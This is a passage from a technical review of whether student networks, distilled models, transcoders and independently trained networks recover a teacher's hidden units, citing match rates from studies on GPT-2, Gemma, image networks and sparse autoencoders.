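The equal-width student had nearly everything the theory requires, including a perfect solution, exact labels with 2,560 numbers per token, and plenty of varied inputs. It still left 27% of the teacher's units unmatched and 2.3% of the variance unexplained. At a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9, it matched only 52.2% of the teacher's units. This agrees with results for equal-width students of artificial teachers, although training stopped after a fixed number of steps, so the student may still have been improving. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't train a student of this kind that was wider than the layer, the case in which the theory predicts the most success.

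The narrow students don't follow the pattern in which all but one of the student's units copy a teacher unit and the last is an average. At a width ratio of 1/8, only about 7% of the student's units were copies. This student still left only 15.2% of the variance unexplained, so most of what it learned must be in units that copy no teacher unit.

The last column of the table shows how well a teacher unit's activity, measured as the mean square of its activation, predicts whether the student matches it. Activity varies by a factor of about 10,000 across the layer. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matched unit is more active than a randomly chosen unmatched one, so 0.5 would mean that activity has no predictive value. Activity predicts matching better as the student gets narrower, but it is predictive even at equal width, where the student could have copied every unit. This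 resembles Tian's finding that students match strong teacher units first.

It also bears on the condition that inputs reach every unit's boundary. Real inputs activate some units far more than others, and a unit that rarely fires gives the student few examples to learn from. The measure doesn't distinguish units that fire rarely from units that fire weakly, so it can't show whether the unmatched units lacked examples or contributed too little error.

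Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether a student can reproduce a teacher unit's effect on the output without having a matching unit. For each teacher unit, they took the tokens on which it was among the 32 most active in the layer. They measured how much further the student's output moved along that unit's outgoing weights on those tokens than on all other tokens. They counted the unit as represented if this difference was at least 70% of the teacher's. With a looser threshold for matches, 7% of the teacher's units were represented without a match in the student with 2,560 units, and 9% were represented with one.

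The evidence that the student represents some teacher units without matching them is not strong. A linear prediction from the student's activations explained 86% of the variance of a typical teacher unit with a match, and 62% for a unit represented without one. It still explained 53% for units in neither group that were chosen to be similarly active.

A student can represent a teacher unit without having any single unit that matches it, as with teacher unit 4300. This unit fires on opening brackets that begin an aside and makes the model more likely to output a bracket. In a student narrower than the teacher, no unit's weights had an alignment above 0.256 with it. One student unit responds to opening brackets, mainly before citations, but it pushes the output in the wrong direction. It contributes −6.2 to the difference along unit 4300's outgoing weights, while the whole student produces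 +1.8.

The positive contributions come from student units that respond to other things, such as dashes, commas, line breaks and digits. The dash unit alone contributes +3.1. Of the 100 tokens on which it fires most strongly, 87 also have unit 4300 among the teacher's most active units. The dash unit also moves the output in the right direction for several other teacher units. Unit 4300's function is therefore divided among student units that are each only loosely related to it. This is one hand-picked example, but a score based on the best single match would miss every case like it.

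Match rates for transcoders are hard to compare with those in the table. The 93% coverage that Shabalin and Piotrowski reported for wide transcoders counts matches in the outgoing weights alone. A transcoder they trained on a layer of another model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, matched only 25.6% of the layer's 131,584 units. Starting the features at the units' own incoming directions raised this to 44.0%, so a poor starting point explains only part of the failure.

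The features that match a unit seem to matter most. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in the input. The cosine between the two responses was about 0.3, both for the whole transcoder and for the matching features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features. In one type of transcoder, the incoming weights of the remaining features also stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine of 0.48, much like those of the units in a lazy student.

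Recurrence across training runs is a less reliable sign of a teacher unit here than in students with near-zero loss. In a transcoder with 262,000 features and a different rule for switching them on, 67,000 features recurred in a second run, but only 13,000 matched a teacher unit, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features did not match one.

### Whether independently trained networks learn the same units

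Networks trained on real data have no teacher to compare against, but the theory can still be tested. If the data determined a set of hidden units, as a teacher does, every network that fitted the data perfectly would contain those units, so separately trained networks should share them.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four convolutional networks from different random starts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of test images correctly. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another network whose activations correlated with it best. In the lowest layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close match. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for matches between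 small groups of units as well as single units, and concluded that there were almost none.

Later work on language models also finds that only a minority of units are shared. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of the small language model GPT-2 trained from different starts. To control for chance, they scored each unit by its best correlation with a unit in another copy, minus its best correlation after a random rotation of that copy's units. At the latest checkpoint they studied, 5.7% of units scored above 0.5. The share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 11.3% at 0.4 and falling to 2.4% at 0.6.

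Nandan and colleagues report that switching off these shared units changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. If so, about 94% of the units in these layers contribute very little, which is surprising enough to need an independent check.

Scores like this one are hard to compare between models of different sizes. An earlier study found a smaller share of universal units in a medium-sized GPT-2 than in the small one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the chance score may grow faster with model size than the real score, which would lower the share even if larger models had just as much in common as smaller ones. Untrained students complicate comparisons between student widths in the same way.

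Dravid and colleagues counted pairs of units in two models that were each other's closest match, without subtracting a baseline. They found hardly any such pairs in untrained networks. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of pairs grew roughly as the total number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. As the total rose 50-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million, the number of pairs therefore rose only 7- to 15-fold, so matched units made up a smaller fraction of the total. Image models showed the same trend. Pairs were counted however weak their correlation, so the matched units are not necessarily close copies.

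If a fixed set of $M$ units had generated the data, the number of shared units should level off once models had learned all of them. It shows no sign of levelling off, so such a set either doesn't exist or is larger than these models can hold. Dravid and colleagues favour an explanation based on superposition. They assume that features always outnumber units and that a feature's importance falls as a power of its rank. The most important features then get their own units, which other models also learn, while each model mixes the less important features differently. The shared units respond to fewer unrelated things as models grow, which this explanation predicts.

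*Complete or Sparse* (2026) similarly finds that individual units are more likely to have a counterpart in another network if they respond to one recognisable thing. This held in all twelve comparisons among four image networks and, more weakly, in three language models.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the coordinates of the hidden states that language models pass from layer to layer. On average, the best single coordinate in one model had a correlation of 0.27 with a given coordinate in another. After a random rotation this fell only to 0.25. Even two copies of the same model, trained from different starts, reached just 0.30. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. These coordinates have no activation function of their own, so a network can mix them much more freely than it can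 mix hidden units, as linear students do with their teacher's units.

Extra width doesn't necessarily increase agreement between training runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce another model's internal activity with only a few features active at a time. Between two runs, 91.8% of features matched at a width of 512, but only 54.5% at a width of 32,768. The wider networks still shared far more features in total, about 17,900 compared with 470. They also had twice as many features active at a time, so width may not be the only cause of the drop.

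One theoretical argument supports looking for shared units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently small networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and their adjacent layers agree up to a linear transformation, then their individual units must agree too. Real tasks may well be hard enough, but the theorem requires networks with little spare capacity, and practical networks often work well after pruning removes most of their weights.

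Networks trained on real data are also usually deeper than the networks that the theorems cover. Tian's deep students matched their teachers best in the lowest layer, and Li and colleagues also found the best matches in the lowest layer of their image networks. In language models, however, Nandan and colleagues found that the share of universal units grew most in the deeper layers. For one transcoder of Gemma 3 4B, features that match a unit made up 22% of the active features in the first half of the model and 53% in the second half.

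A likely reason is that early layers pack more features into each unit, including features for particular pairs of words. Researchers can partly avoid the problem of depth by recording the inputs and outputs of one layer, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did, because that layer on its own is a network with one hidden layer. Ordinary training does not give each layer its own target outputs.

### Students that agree imperfectly with their teachers

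Distillation tests whether practical training makes a student's outputs match its teacher's, a weaker requirement than recovering the teacher's hidden units. Researchers call this agreement fidelity. According to *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Stanton and colleagues observed in 2021 that perfect fidelity is often neither attainable nor necessary for good performance. The 2025 study trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible, but no student's top predictions matched its teacher's on every test example.

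A student can match its teacher's accuracy while making different mistakes, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement (*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, 2026). *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models on reasoning tasks. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found a strong correlation, but it measured performance as each student's improvement over training on ordinary labels, which removes differences that exist between students regardless of the teacher.

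*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared students with their teachers in 30 pairs of networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs, and on average more than halved the divergence between them. But a student with about 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher as one trained without distillation. On some examples, students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation moved their predictions towards the teacher's mistakes. Two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher, so networks don't have to be similar to agree closely in function.

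Most distilled students don't match their teacher's outputs exactly, so the zero-loss theorems don't apply to them, and their units could differ from the teacher's for that reason alone. This doesn't rule out a closer match. Martinelli and colleagues aimed for one by training wide students for very long runs, and they recovered most of the units of several image classifiers.

### What a pre-trained teacher adds and leaves out

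A pre-trained teacher has units of very unequal importance, weights that reflect real inputs, and many units that rarely fire. If students recover such a teacher, then recovery doesn't require the nearly orthogonal units of a random teacher. But a pre-trained teacher could also be easier to recover, because gradient descent has already found its units once.

A student that recovers the teacher's hidden units has matched the teacher, including its mistakes, so the result is about the teacher and not the data. The teacher also gives the student exact numbers to learn from, whereas an image dataset usually gives one category per image, and the experimenter knows that a network of the student's type can produce the teacher's numbers.

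With real data, there is no assurance that the function being learned has the same form as the student, and a close match between their outputs doesn't establish that it does. In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) started from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Their student was a single ReLU unit applied repeatedly, with each output appended to the input for the next step. It agreed with the network's predictions on about 99% of test images.

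This student learned from a record of the network's internal activations, which carry far more information than labels. Its one weight vector is also very long. Magen and colleagues prove that such a unit needs on the order of $ns+s^2$ weights to simulate any network with $s$ units and $n$ inputs, enough to store all the weights of the original network. But counting matched units between these two networks would be meaningless, since the student has only one unit. The same could be true of a network trained on photographs, if the process that produced the labels has no hidden units like the network's.
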